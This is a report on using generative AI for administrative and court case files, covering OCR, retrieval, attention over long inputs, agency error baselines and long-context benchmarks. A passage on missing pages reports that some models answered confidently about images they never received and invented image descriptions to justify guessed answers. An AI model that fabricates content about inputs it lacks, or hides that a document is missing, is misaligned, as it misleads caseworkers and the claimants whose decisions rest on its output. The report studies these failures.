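# Generative AI on complex case files: where models go wrong and whether caseworkers notice

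## Case files, generative models and the caseworkers who check them

A case file is all the documents, forms, notes and records on which one administrative or court decision is based. Asylum claims, unemployment benefit claims and lawsuits over unpaid debts all have case files. In this report, "caseworker" means anyone who prepares, checks or decides a case, including adjudicators, claims examiners and court reviewers.

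US government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, and they often fall behind (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). During the pandemic, the share of unemployment benefits that states paid on time fell from 90% to 52%. Such backlogs are one reason public bodies have turned to generative AI, software that writes text in response to text. It can summarise a file, look up policy, draft questions to the parties or propose an outcome, and a caseworker is supposed to check its output.

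### What a file contains and what makes it hard

*Federal Workers' Compensation* (2008), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes in unusual detail the claim files of US federal employees hurt at work. The Department of Labor pays these workers part of their lost wages, and the amount depends on their rate of pay, insurance deductions, marital status and dependants. The employing agency supplies some of this information on the claim form, and the worker supplies more each year on an eligibility questionnaire. The file also accumulates medical reports and correspondence.

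Much of the difficulty comes from facts that change while the old version stays in the file. One employing agency told the compensation office that the office was paying a worker at the wrong rate. Nearly four years later, a reviewer the agency sent to go through the file found the wrong rate still in use and an overpayment of almost $127,000. In another case, a claimant reported the death of a spouse on two annual forms, and no examiner reduced the payment. In a third, the office kept paying for over two and a half years after the claimant died, and by the time it stopped, the file held more than 20 letters returned as undeliverable. The facts were in the file in each case, but nobody had put them together. Aggregation means producing an answer that depends on facts scattered over many documents.

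Files also have gaps. In 2006, 14% of the compensation files that the office sampled either lacked the annual form or held an incomplete one that the examiner had not followed up. Files can also lack facts that nobody reported, so even a perfect reading would miss that a claimant had gone back to work without telling anyone.

Where evidence does exist, it may conflict. The worker's doctor and one chosen by the office can disagree about an injury, and if their reports carry equal weight, the examiner must appoint a third doctor, called a "referee physician". GAO's *Office of Workers' Compensation Programs* (2002) found that examiners often failed to recognise such conflicts and so did not appoint a referee.

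The state of the papers also makes case files hard to work with. Older documents arrive as scanned images, which software must convert to text before anyone can search them. The same letter may appear three times because the claimant, the employer and a lawyer each sent a copy. A corrected form may sit two hundred pages after the form it replaces, with nothing on the earlier one to show that it has been replaced.

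The rules are also harder to apply when they depend on a combination of facts. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, give an example from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US programme formerly known as food stamps. An elderly client on Social Security may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a client aged 22 to 59 without a legal disability may not. The receipt for the journey is the same in both cases, so the caseworker can't tell whether the cost is deductible without finding the client's age and disability status, which may be on other pages.

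### An unemployment claim from start to finish

Unemployment insurance is a good example because the file usually contains two accounts of the same event. Magesh and colleagues, who worked with Colorado's labour department, describe the process. A worker files a claim explaining how and why the job ended. The agency notifies the employer, who gives details of the separation and may dispute the claim, for instance by alleging misconduct or a resignation without good reason. The adjudicator must establish whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and became unemployed through no fault of their own.

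Suppose a claimant writes that she quit and mentions in passing that the night shift was short-staffed and unsafe. The employer replies that she walked out. Both statements can be true, but neither is enough to decide the case. The adjudicator has to find out what the danger was, whether she raised it with a manager and what the manager did, and then judge whether those facts meet the legal test. To gather the facts, the adjudicator sends written questions to one or both parties, a stage called fact-finding. It can take weeks because each answer may call for another question, though an undisputed layoff may need no questions.

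A claim can raise issues other than the separation. The U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Reports Handbook No. 401* (2000) has separate codes for issues such as whether the claimant is available for work, is looking for it, has other income or has refused a suitable job. The law is also long, with nearly 400,000 words in the part of Colorado's code that covers labour and employment. Adjudicators can take many years to be seen as experienced, and one in California was still called "the new guy" after 17.

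Either party can appeal to an administrative law judge. Separately, state and federal quality teams review a random selection of decisions every quarter. This is a sampling check, which estimates how many outputs are faulty by reviewing a small selection of them. The UK Home Office calls its version dip sampling. The U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook 301* (2005) set the federal standard, which required at least 75% of a state's sampled decisions to pass with a score of 95 or 100 points.

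### How a generative model produces text

A generative model, or "model" for short, is an AI system that produces text by predicting one token at a time from the text it receives. A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. When a caseworker enters a claimant's statement followed by an instruction to summarise it, software splits both into tokens, and the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers over a vast quantity of text until its predictions come close to the tokens that actually follow. Further training steers it towards answers that people find useful and correct.

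Generating text by prediction works remarkably well, but no step in the basic loop compares a finished sentence with the file. If a statement says that the claimant "left after the argument", the summary could plausibly continue with either "she resigned" or "she was dismissed". In unemployment law, these raise different questions and often lead to opposite results. Developers can have the model review its own draft, which catches many errors, but the model produces that review by the same kind of prediction.

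A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take in at once. When a file is too long for the window, or processing all of it would cost too much, the agency can use retrieval, in which software searches the file for passages that seem relevant and gives the model only those. Passages the search misses cannot influence the answer. Some systems attach source citations, which link a statement in the output to the passage that supports it so that the caseworker can look it up.

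The two most important kinds of error are omissions and fabrications. An omission is a fact that matters to the decision but is missing from the output. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a statement in the output that the file does not support. Omissions lower recall, which is the share of what the model should have stated or flagged that it actually did. Fabrications lower precision, which is the share of what the model stated or flagged that is right.

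Say that ten facts in a file matter to the decision, and that a model writes a summary of eight statements. Six correctly report facts from among the ten, and two have no basis in the file. Then

- precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%, with two fabrications;
- recall is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, with four omissions.

If a case file contains ten relevant facts, a summary that reports only one of them, correctly, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. A claim that a system is "95% accurate" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the figure refers to precision or recall.

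### What agencies ask of models, and the human check

Gosciak and colleagues report that governments already use models for translation, summaries and chatbots that answer questions about an agency's own policies. In Los Angeles, the company Nava built a chatbot for caseworkers at non-profit organisations, who help clients with a dozen or more benefit programmes and cannot be expert in all of them. The Colorado tool drafts fact-finding questions for adjudicators, who later tried it out in a controlled trial. It suggests topics from the two parties' accounts, such as an "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator selects topics, and the tool turns them into questions that the adjudicator can edit or delete. Researchers have also used a model in an audit of California default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant does not respond.

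A model's error does more harm the closer its task is to the decision. A clumsy question may waste a week. If a summary omits the claimant's safety complaint and nobody opens the original, the complaint can drop out of the case. The risk is greatest when a model recommends a finding, such as that the claimant quit without good cause, because the error then needs only a signature to become the decision. An older automated system shows the harm that can follow. Michigan introduced it in 2013 to identify fraudulent unemployment claims, and it falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000.

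The usual safeguard is a person who reads the output, corrects it and remains responsible for the decision. Gosciak and colleagues give this as a reason for building tools for caseworkers rather than for clients, because a trained professional can stop a wrong answer before it reaches anyone. The safeguard can fail if caseworkers follow the model when it is wrong (over-reliance, the tendency to which is called automation bias) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). A caseworker who rewrites every draft from scratch avoids over-reliance but also throws out the model's correct work, so the agency gains nothing from the tool.

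### How often agencies err without a model

Whether a model that gets one case in ten wrong would be an improvement depends on how often people get such cases wrong. For agencies working without AI, Magesh and colleagues quote error rates of 20–40% in the Labor Department's workers' compensation system and 44% for SNAP denials. Both figures trace back to government data, but neither is the share of people who received the wrong decision.

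For workers' compensation, they cite the 2008 GAO report. The closest match in it is an internal review of six district offices. In five of them, more than 20% of the sampled payments were inaccurate or lacked documents to support the amount, and one office reached 43%. These errors do not concern whether the worker was entitled to compensation. At one office, almost all the payments counted as errors had files with too little information to tell whether the amount was right. A first payment also counted as an error if a second examiner had not properly certified it, even if the amount was correct.

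Other ways of counting give very different numbers for the same programme. The Labor Department put improper payments in 2006 at 0.04%, based on a sample of 102 payments, of which one was wrong, by $228. A federal payment-accuracy page, *Office of Workers' Compensation*, gives 97.2% accuracy for 2025. That figure is a share of the dollars paid, so many small mistakes can count for less than one large one. The best evidence on the quality of decisions is older. GAO estimated in 2002 that reviewers had overturned or sent back 25% of some 8,100 appealed decisions because of problems with the original handling. The problem was how the examiner had weighed the evidence in 21% of the appealed decisions and mismanagement of the file in 4%. In one case, the appeals board had waited more than ten months for a file that never came. People appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so the rate among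 all decisions was probably lower.

The claim that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect needs a larger correction. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which runs the programme nationally, did report a 44% error rate for 2022, but that rate covers terminations and suspensions as well as denials. It counts a case as an error if the decision was wrong, the notice to the household was late or unclear, or the agency broke a procedural rule. For 2023, the agency's page *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a total of 44.5%, with the decision itself inaccurate in 17% of cases, so the claim overstates wrong decisions by a factor of about two and a half. The rate also leaves out some failures. According to the Food Research & Action Center (2026), a denial counts as proper even if the applicant could not get through to a caseworker for the required interview. State rates for 2024 ranged from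 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), so the national average is a poor guide to any one office.

Unemployment insurance has the most useful baseline because its auditors go beyond the file. They sample denied claims, verify the facts on record, obtain missing information and do new fact-finding. According to *Workers Denied*, by the advocacy group National Employment Law Project, these audits found that between 9% and 19% of denials over ten years were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled to benefits on the law and the facts. The rate varies with the reason for denial. The group's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) puts the 2020 rate at about 18% for denials over insufficient earnings and 10% for denials over how the job ended.

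Even this figure is not directly comparable to a model's test score. Some improper denials happen because an employer sent in false or incomplete information or because a worker misunderstood a question. The adjudicator may have read such a file perfectly and still reached the wrong result. Most tests of models measure only whether the output matches the documents, so a model could score 95% on such a test and barely change the improper denial rate.

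Earlier reviews also provide a discouraging baseline for how well people check case files. The compensation office required an experienced examiner to certify the first payment on every claim, yet its 2006 audit found calculation errors in about 14% of the first payments it sampled. Two decades earlier, GAO's *Office of Workers' Compensation Programs Needs to Improve Procedures* had traced most payment errors to staff who mishandled or failed to follow up on information already in the file. Supervisors had reviewed more than half of the faulty transactions without noticing anything wrong.

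## How documents are read and passages selected

A model that works on a case file often receives only part of it, prepared by other software. That software turns scanned pages into text, splits the text into pieces and, if the agency uses retrieval, selects which pieces to pass on. A page can be lost at any of these steps.

The Default Assistant, a Stanford tool for checking debt-collection cases, goes through all of these steps. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues describe how they built it with help from staff at a California court in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*. The tool checks whether the plaintiffs, companies that buy unpaid debts, have met seven legal requirements. For example, the papers must document every sale of the debt since the original lender wrote it off. A file averages about 55 pages and holds a complaint, a request for judgment and often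 one or more sworn declarations with business records attached. Some documents are digital text and others are scanned images.

### From scanned page to text

Optical character recognition (OCR) finds the writing on a scanned page, identifies the characters and puts the lines into reading order. The Stanford team compared several OCR programs and inspected ten cases by hand before choosing Microsoft's Azure AI Document Intelligence. It marks tables, headings and pairs of labels and values, such as "date of last payment" and the date beside it.

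The position of a number often determines its meaning. In a payment ledger, $412.50 means one thing under "payment" and another under "balance". If the software skips an empty cell and shifts the rest of the row to the left, it can read every figure correctly but put some in the wrong columns. With handwriting, a hurried 1 looks like a 7, and the software may insert a note from the margin into the middle of a typed sentence. A "received" stamp may be the only evidence that an appeal arrived on time, but if the stamp overlaps print, the software may misread both.

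Many current models can also read the page image directly, which preserves the layout. Their mistakes may be harder to spot than OCR errors, though. OCR often turns a smudged word into obvious nonsense, while a model that predicts text may replace it with a word that fits the sentence.

### From text to retrieved pages

The software next splits the text into chunks. The Default Assistant makes each page one chunk, which keeps a table with its heading and footnotes. Other systems cut at a fixed length, such as the 512-token chunks that AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) used for hospital records in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Medical Question Answering*. Any cut can separate things that belong together. If a table runs onto a second page, the second chunk lacks the column headings. A letter may explain on page one that it corrects an earlier statement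 but give the corrected income on page two.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Developers train the embedding model so that passages about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software converts the question in the same way and compares it with every chunk, usually by cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a chunk vector d,

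cosine similarity = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it means that only direction counts. If a question has the vector (2, 1), a chunk at (4, 2) points in the same direction and scores 1. A chunk at (1, 2) scores (2 + 2) ÷ (√5 × √5), or 0.8. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

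The software ranks the chunks by score and passes the top k to the model. In the Default Assistant, k is 4 or 10 depending on the requirement, so in a file of 55 pages the model sees about 7% or 18% of the pages at a time. The usual measure of how well this works is recall at k:

recall at k = relevant chunks among the top k ÷ all relevant chunks in the file

If eight pages are relevant and six of them are in the top ten, recall at 10 is 75%. Recall at 4 cannot exceed 50% in this case, even if the ranking is perfect.

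A high similarity score means that a chunk is about the right subject, but the chunk may still be out of date or about the wrong person. An old income form and the form that replaced it contain nearly the same words, so they get nearly the same score, and nothing in the formula favours the later one. If a mother and daughter are both called Maria Lopez, a page that gives the name without a date of birth could be about either of them. Duplicates can also crowd out other passages, since three copies of one letter can fill three of the four places.

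Developers have partial remedies. AlMannaa and colleagues combined vector search with keyword search, which favours exact matches and gives more weight to rare words. This helps with account numbers and unusual surnames, which embeddings tend not to distinguish well. They merged the two rankings by giving each chunk a score of 1 ÷ (c + rank) in each list, where c is a constant, and adding the scores, so that chunks near the top of both lists scored highest. They then put the selected chunks in date order, which at least shows the model which of two forms came later. They also tried giving the model the whole note that a matching chunk came from, to restore the context lost when the note was split.

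The Default Assistant relies more on narrow questions. It divides each legal requirement into smaller ones and searches for each separately. Later searches can use facts that earlier ones found. Worledge and colleagues report that the software rarely missed the relevant pages in the 20 cases they used for development. They also used those cases to improve the wording of the searches, so retrieval is probably somewhat worse on new files.

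### How small losses multiply

Suppose that a finding about a claimant's earnings over eight months needs eight pages, one payslip for each month. If retrieval finds each page with probability 0.95, and a miss on one page has no bearing on the others, the probability of finding all eight is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

With an average recall of 95%, retrieval misses at least one payslip in about a third of files that contain eight, and the total comes out too low. To find all eight in 95% of files, retrieval would have to find each page 99.4% of the time.

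Success rates also multiply from one step to the next. For example, if OCR reads a page correctly 98% of the time, retrieval finds it 95% of the time and the model uses it correctly 97% of the time (illustrative rates), all three steps succeed for a single page about 90% of the time, and for all eight pages about 44% of the time.

In practice, misses are rarely independent. Eight payslips from one employer share a layout, so a search that finds one will probably find the others, and a scanner fault may spoil the whole batch. In the extreme case, retrieval finds all eight or none, and the probability of a complete set rises from 66% to 95%. Retrieving some pages can also exclude others. If the software returns ten pages and five are copies of the employment contract, it can return at most five payslips. As long as each payslip has a 95% chance of being found, the probability of a complete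 set cannot fall below 60%, because the chance of missing at least one is at most eight times 5%, or 40%.

This is a reason to break up questions, as the Default Assistant does, because a search that needs one page is much more likely to succeed than one that needs eight. But the tool treats a requirement as failed if any of its parts fails, so a single missed page can still produce the wrong recommendation.

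### One search, repeated searches or the whole file

An agency can avoid some of these losses by letting the model search again when the first results fall short, or by giving it the whole file. A model that chooses its own next step is called an agent. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single search, an agent and reading the full text, using 1,124 questions about 103 novels. The English novels averaged more than 250,000 tokens. In the single search, the model received the three best chunks of 512 tokens. The agent could run up to eight such searches, and the full-text model received the entire novel. Models with room for a million tokens answered the following percentages of questions correctly.

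| Model | One search | Repeated searches | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (with reasoning) | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |

With one search, the 12 models tested differed little, scoring between 43.5% and 52.3%. Whether they answered correctly depended mainly on whether the search returned the right three chunks. When the models worked as agents and could search again, at least one of them solved 73% of the questions that none had solved with a single search. But models that tended to give wrong answers instead of admitting they didn't know did worse as agents, probably because they stopped searching too early. Accuracy was also lower on questions that took more searches. Du and colleagues suggest that these questions were harder and that each search brought in more irrelevant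 text.

The test put the single search at a disadvantage, because three chunks are less than 1% of an average novel, a much smaller share than the Default Assistant retrieves. Novels also lack the duplicate letters and replaced forms that cause trouble in case files. Still, the stronger models gained so much from the whole text that retrieval looks like a poor choice for a file that fits in the context window. A 55-page file is probably less than 50,000 tokens, and the Default Assistant runs on GPT-4.1, which can take a million. Retrieval was therefore a design choice, and Worledge and colleagues do not report comparing it with supplying the whole file.

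For larger files, agents have since improved. *SCOUT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *SagaScale*, describes an agent that searches the original text for exact words instead of using chunks and vectors. It skims some passages, reads others closely, and notes useful findings in short statements that point to their source passages. At intervals it compares its notes with the question and lists what is still missing, then finally answers from the notes alone. On two sets of questions about long documents, the agent matched or beat leading models that had read the full text, while using up to eight times fewer tokens. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the whole-text systems included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so part of the difference may come from the underlying models.

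Zhang and colleagues assume that a small part of the document is enough to answer any one question. This works for "When did she last work?", which a single page may settle, but less well for "Did the employer ever warn her?", because to show that the answer is no, an agent has to go through everything that might contain a warning.

Besides costing more to process, longer text can make a model less accurate. AlMannaa and colleagues found that well-configured retrieval beat giving the model the full patient record. When they gave the model QwQ 32B only the notes known to be relevant, its correctness score on one set of open-ended questions was 82.0, against 75.5 with the whole record. The models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. An agency that runs a small model on its own computers,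 perhaps for privacy, may therefore have good reason to use retrieval even when the whole file would fit in the model's input.

### Answers about pages the model never read

The failures described so far give the model the wrong pages, but sometimes it receives no page at all, because an upload failed or OCR extracted nothing from a faint scan. An empty chunk matches no question, so retrieval never returns it, and the text the model receives doesn't show that the page exists. If the model then answers as though it had read the document, the answer gives no sign of the failure.

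OpenAI has tested something close to this by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and counting how often a model answered anyway. *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) reported that OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 11, 2025) reported higher rates for later models when the prompts set strict rules for the form of the answer, at 34.3% for GPT-5.1 and 88.8% for GPT-5.2.

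OpenAI attributed part of the increase to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to mention that the image is missing. GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over reporting the missing image. Under looser output rules, its rate was 54%, against 34.1% for GPT-5.1, so strict formats explain much of the rise but not all of it. This matters for public bodies because their software often requires a date, an amount or a yes or no for a database field. A form that also accepts "document missing or unreadable" allows the model to report the problem.

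The Default Assistant must choose between "Satisfied" and "Not Satisfied", but it flags a requirement whenever it finds too little evidence. If the page that proves a debt is missing, the tool will probably raise a false alarm, which a reviewer can clear up by opening the file. The rule doesn't help if the missing page contradicts the claim. For example, without a later statement showing a lower balance, the remaining papers may look consistent.

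Reading a model's explanation may not reveal that it answered without an image. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined the reasoning of models that had received no image and found that their descriptions did not differ noticeably from descriptions of real images. The models often described an image that would justify their answer, without mentioning that they had guessed the answer from the question.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces this behaviour to training. If the answer is usually predictable from the question, a model can ignore the image and lose hardly any accuracy. Ordinary training also includes no questions with the image missing, so the model never learns how to handle them. Across ten models, extra training on mismatched images reduced the rate of unfounded answers from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models sometimes declined to answer about valid images.

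More recent commercial models may do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs", or invent material the user never supplied. Anthropic tested an earlier model on problems closer to office work than missing charts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the results, reports that the tests included 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders.

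Before the model runs, an agency can use ordinary software to count the pages, list those that yielded almost no text and show the list to the caseworker. This catches a blank scan but not another claimant's payslip filed by mistake, because the payslip is readable and looks relevant. The extra training had the same weakness. It eliminated answers about blank images, but the remaining errors involved images that were of the expected type and still the wrong ones.

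## What happens as the file gets longer

Giving a model the whole file avoids losing information in retrieval, but a model that can accept a long file may still use it badly. In the tests with novels and patient records, some models did best with the full text and others with only the relevant passages. How much length hurts performance depends on the model and on how much of the file the question requires. Length hurts partly because of attention, the calculation that determines how much each token counts.

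### How attention spreads over a long text

Most current models process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, the model computes a query vector for the token it is working on, and a key vector and a value vector for every token it can draw on. It compares the query q with each key kᵢ to get a score:

sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) ÷ √d

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing just because the vectors are long. A function called softmax then turns the scores of all n tokens into weights:

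wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Finally, the model multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others.

Suppose that one token holds the relevant fact and scores 10, and that every other token scores 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,026 and exp(0) is 1, the relevant token's weight among n tokens is 22,026 ÷ (22,026 + n − 1). It gets about 69% of the weight among 10,000 tokens. Its share falls to about 10% among 200,000 tokens, or around 300 pages of ordinary print, purely because there are more tokens.

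In this example, raising the relevant token's score slightly, to 13, would restore its 69% share, because each extra point multiplies exp(s) by about 2.7. Text that resembles the relevant passage reduces that share much faster than irrelevant text does. If 20 of the original 10,000 tokens come from an outdated version of the same form and score 9, the share drops from 69% to 11%, nearly as far as it would if 190,000 irrelevant tokens were added.

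Real models are much less fragile than this. Each layer has many attention heads, which compute separate scores and can pick out different things, and later layers can build on the results of earlier ones. Developers also train models on long texts, so the models learn to give relevant tokens scores high enough to stand out. And a weight of 10% doesn't mean a 10% chance of finding the fact, because the other 90% is split among so many unrelated tokens that their values may largely cancel out. The formula explains why a longer file could make a model less reliable, but measuring the size of that effect requires tests.

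### Wrong answers with the evidence in reach

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether overlooking the relevant page fully explains a model's mistakes in a long file. They took short problems that models usually handle well: school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, programming tasks, and an exercise that lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays by the investor Paul Graham. In a separate run, they told the model to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

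When essays were added to bring the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, copied 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, about as many as without the essays. But its accuracy in answering the problems fell by 24.2%. Across the experiments, the researchers report drops of 13.9% to 85%, all at input lengths the models officially supported.

They then tried to remove the distraction by replacing the essays with blank spaces, but both small models still lost accuracy on every task. Next, the researchers masked the filler, which excludes it from the attention calculation, so that n in the softmax formula counted only the evidence and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy dropped by 50 points on the sums and by 21 points on the exam questions. Dilution can't explain that loss, because nothing was left to dilute the evidence. But the evidence was still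 positioned 30,000 tokens before the question, and Du, Tian and colleagues link the loss to a bias towards certain positions, which models acquire in training. Distance can't fully explain the loss either, because accuracy still fell by up to 20% when the evidence stood right next to the question and the blanks came before both.

"Perfect retrieval" slightly overstates what the test showed, because the model copied the text and solved the problem in separate runs. A model that can copy a passage on request may still fail to use it when working out an answer. In either case, the remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant text first and then solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only the copy. When Du, Tian and colleagues tried this with about 26,000 tokens of filler, the score of Mistral 7B, the other small model, on the mathematics problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The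 *SCOUT* search agent described earlier does something similar when it answers from its notes alone.

Larger commercial models of the period did better. With up to 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the sums and mostly lost only a few points on other tasks, although a Claude model lost 67.6 points on the exam questions. The researchers did not check whether these models could copy the evidence, because they sometimes refused to recite it. All the models are now old, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to how a system an agency might buy today would perform. The experiment does show why a supplier who demonstrates that a model can locate any sentence in a file has given only weak evidence that it will answer questions about the file correctly.

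### Questions about people who are not in the file

All of those problems had an answer in the text, but caseworkers also ask questions that have none, such as what a claimant's sister earned when no document mentions a sister. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) used 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on both kinds of question. Software filled a database with invented facts, then used templates to generate documents from it. The correct response to every question was therefore known, so neither people nor other models had to judge the responses. Some of the unanswerable questions concerned people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others asked for details that a particular document left out. Any specific answer to these questions was made up.

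With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of these trick questions, and the median model to about 25%. The lowest rate for any model was 3.19% at 128,000 tokens and 10.25% at 200,000. Comparing these three lowest rates exaggerates the effect of length, because they come from different groups of models. Only 11 of the 35 models were tested at 200,000 tokens, and GLM 4.5 was not one of them. Qwen3 Next, which had the lowest rate at that length, rose about three points from 7.04% at 32,000 tokens. GLM 4.6 also started at 7.04% but reached almost 70%, so an agency that tried out both models only on short files would have had no reason to prefer one over the other.

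A model that is good at finding facts in a file can still fabricate answers often. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of questions about a single document correctly at 32,000 tokens, but on trick questions about things the file did not contain, Llama fabricated answers 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%. A test without trick questions would not have shown this difference.

Across all question types, the 11 models lost an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. Losses ranged from 11.2 points for Qwen3 Next to 55.6 for GLM 4.6. Without GLM 4.6, the average loss would be 20.8 points.

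Accuracy fell most on aggregation questions, which asked for things like counts, totals and comparisons across documents. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B scored about 93% both on these and on questions about a single document. At 200,000 tokens, it scored 82% on the single-document questions and 61% on the aggregation questions. A total depends on every document that contributes to it, and a longer file usually has more of them, while a single-document question still depends on just one. Small error rates therefore compound, as with the eight payslips, and length also makes a mistake on each document more likely. Roig adds calculation errors and limits on working memory as possible causes.

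Long inputs also made some models repeat themselves until they hit the output limit. This was more common at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of its answers at temperature 0, compared with 0.05% at temperature 1. Agencies may prefer temperature 0 because it makes outputs more consistent from run to run, so they should check for this repetition.

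Roig ran the tests around the end of 2025 and did not include commercial models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. The results matter most to agencies that run a downloaded model on their own computers. These agencies should test the model on files as long as their real ones.

### Finding one fact

Finding a single passage is the easiest task a caseworker might give a model with a long file. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 questions about real documents in English and Chinese, with texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Leading models drafted the questions and experts checked them. Leading models averaged above 80 out of 100 on retrieving and ranking passages, but 57.7 on aggregation. Models scored 7 to 11 points lower when a question required evidence from across the document than when one part was enough.

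When the benchmark launched, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 73.4. Most models did worse on longer texts, but Gemini scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000. With 250 questions at each length, a difference that small could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best models can now read 256,000 tokens but have difficulty connecting the information in them. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since done very well on a test where passages are considerably harder to find.

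### Telling similar facts apart

That test is MRCR v2, which OpenAI publishes. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user repeatedly asks for similar pieces of writing, such as poems on the same subject. It must then reproduce a particular one, such as the second. The hardest version scatters eight near-identical requests through the text. Case files pose a similar problem when they contain, say, five medical reports by the same doctor in the same format. The test also resembles the example of the outdated form, where a few similar tokens received most of the weight.

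Long texts were still a serious weakness in March 2026. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts of roughly 500,000 to a million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 96.3% on texts of the lengths used for GPT-5.4 and 100% on texts half as long. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 73.8% and 91.5% respectively.

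So the best models now have little trouble telling similar passages apart on this test, even in texts far longer than most case files. But these scores are the highest that OpenAI obtained at any effort setting, and an agency using a cheaper setting may get worse results. The test question also specifies which copy to return, whereas a caseworker who asks for a claimant's current address leaves the model to work out which of five letters is the right one.

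### Adding up facts from the whole file

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests aggregation directly. Half of the test uses short texts, such as text messages and app reviews, each with a date and a user number. A typical question asks which category is most common, how many messages are spam or whether one kind became more frequent after a certain date. Any single message is easy to sort, and the researchers removed the few examples that two weaker models both got wrong. The difficulty is in sorting hundreds or thousands of messages and keeping count.

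The other half uses transcripts of a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for hours at a time. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, and their records supply the correct totals. These transcripts are more like a case file, because people interrupt each other, return to old events and sometimes revise what happened.

The table gives scores out of 100 by length in tokens.

| Model | Messages, 8,000 | Messages, 32,000 | Messages, 128,000 | Transcripts, 55,000 | Transcripts, 175,000 |
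|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score barely declined with length on LongBench Pro, scored 63 points lower here with 128,000 tokens of messages than with 8,000. Much of that decline occurred because the model often reasoned about the messages at such length that it hit its output limit before answering. This happened on 64% of questions at 256,000 tokens. Its score fell much less on the transcripts, where fewer lines matter to each question.

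The scores also somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because wrong counts earn partial credit. A count off by one earns 0.75 of a point and a count off by five earns about 0.24, but a benefit payment based on either would be wrong.

Misjudging individual messages was a minor cause of error. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct category next to every message, scores for the four models they tested rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models mostly failed at picking out the relevant messages and adding them up. GPT-5 also scored 16 to 18 points lower on the transcripts when it had to search for passages in up to five steps than when it received the full text.

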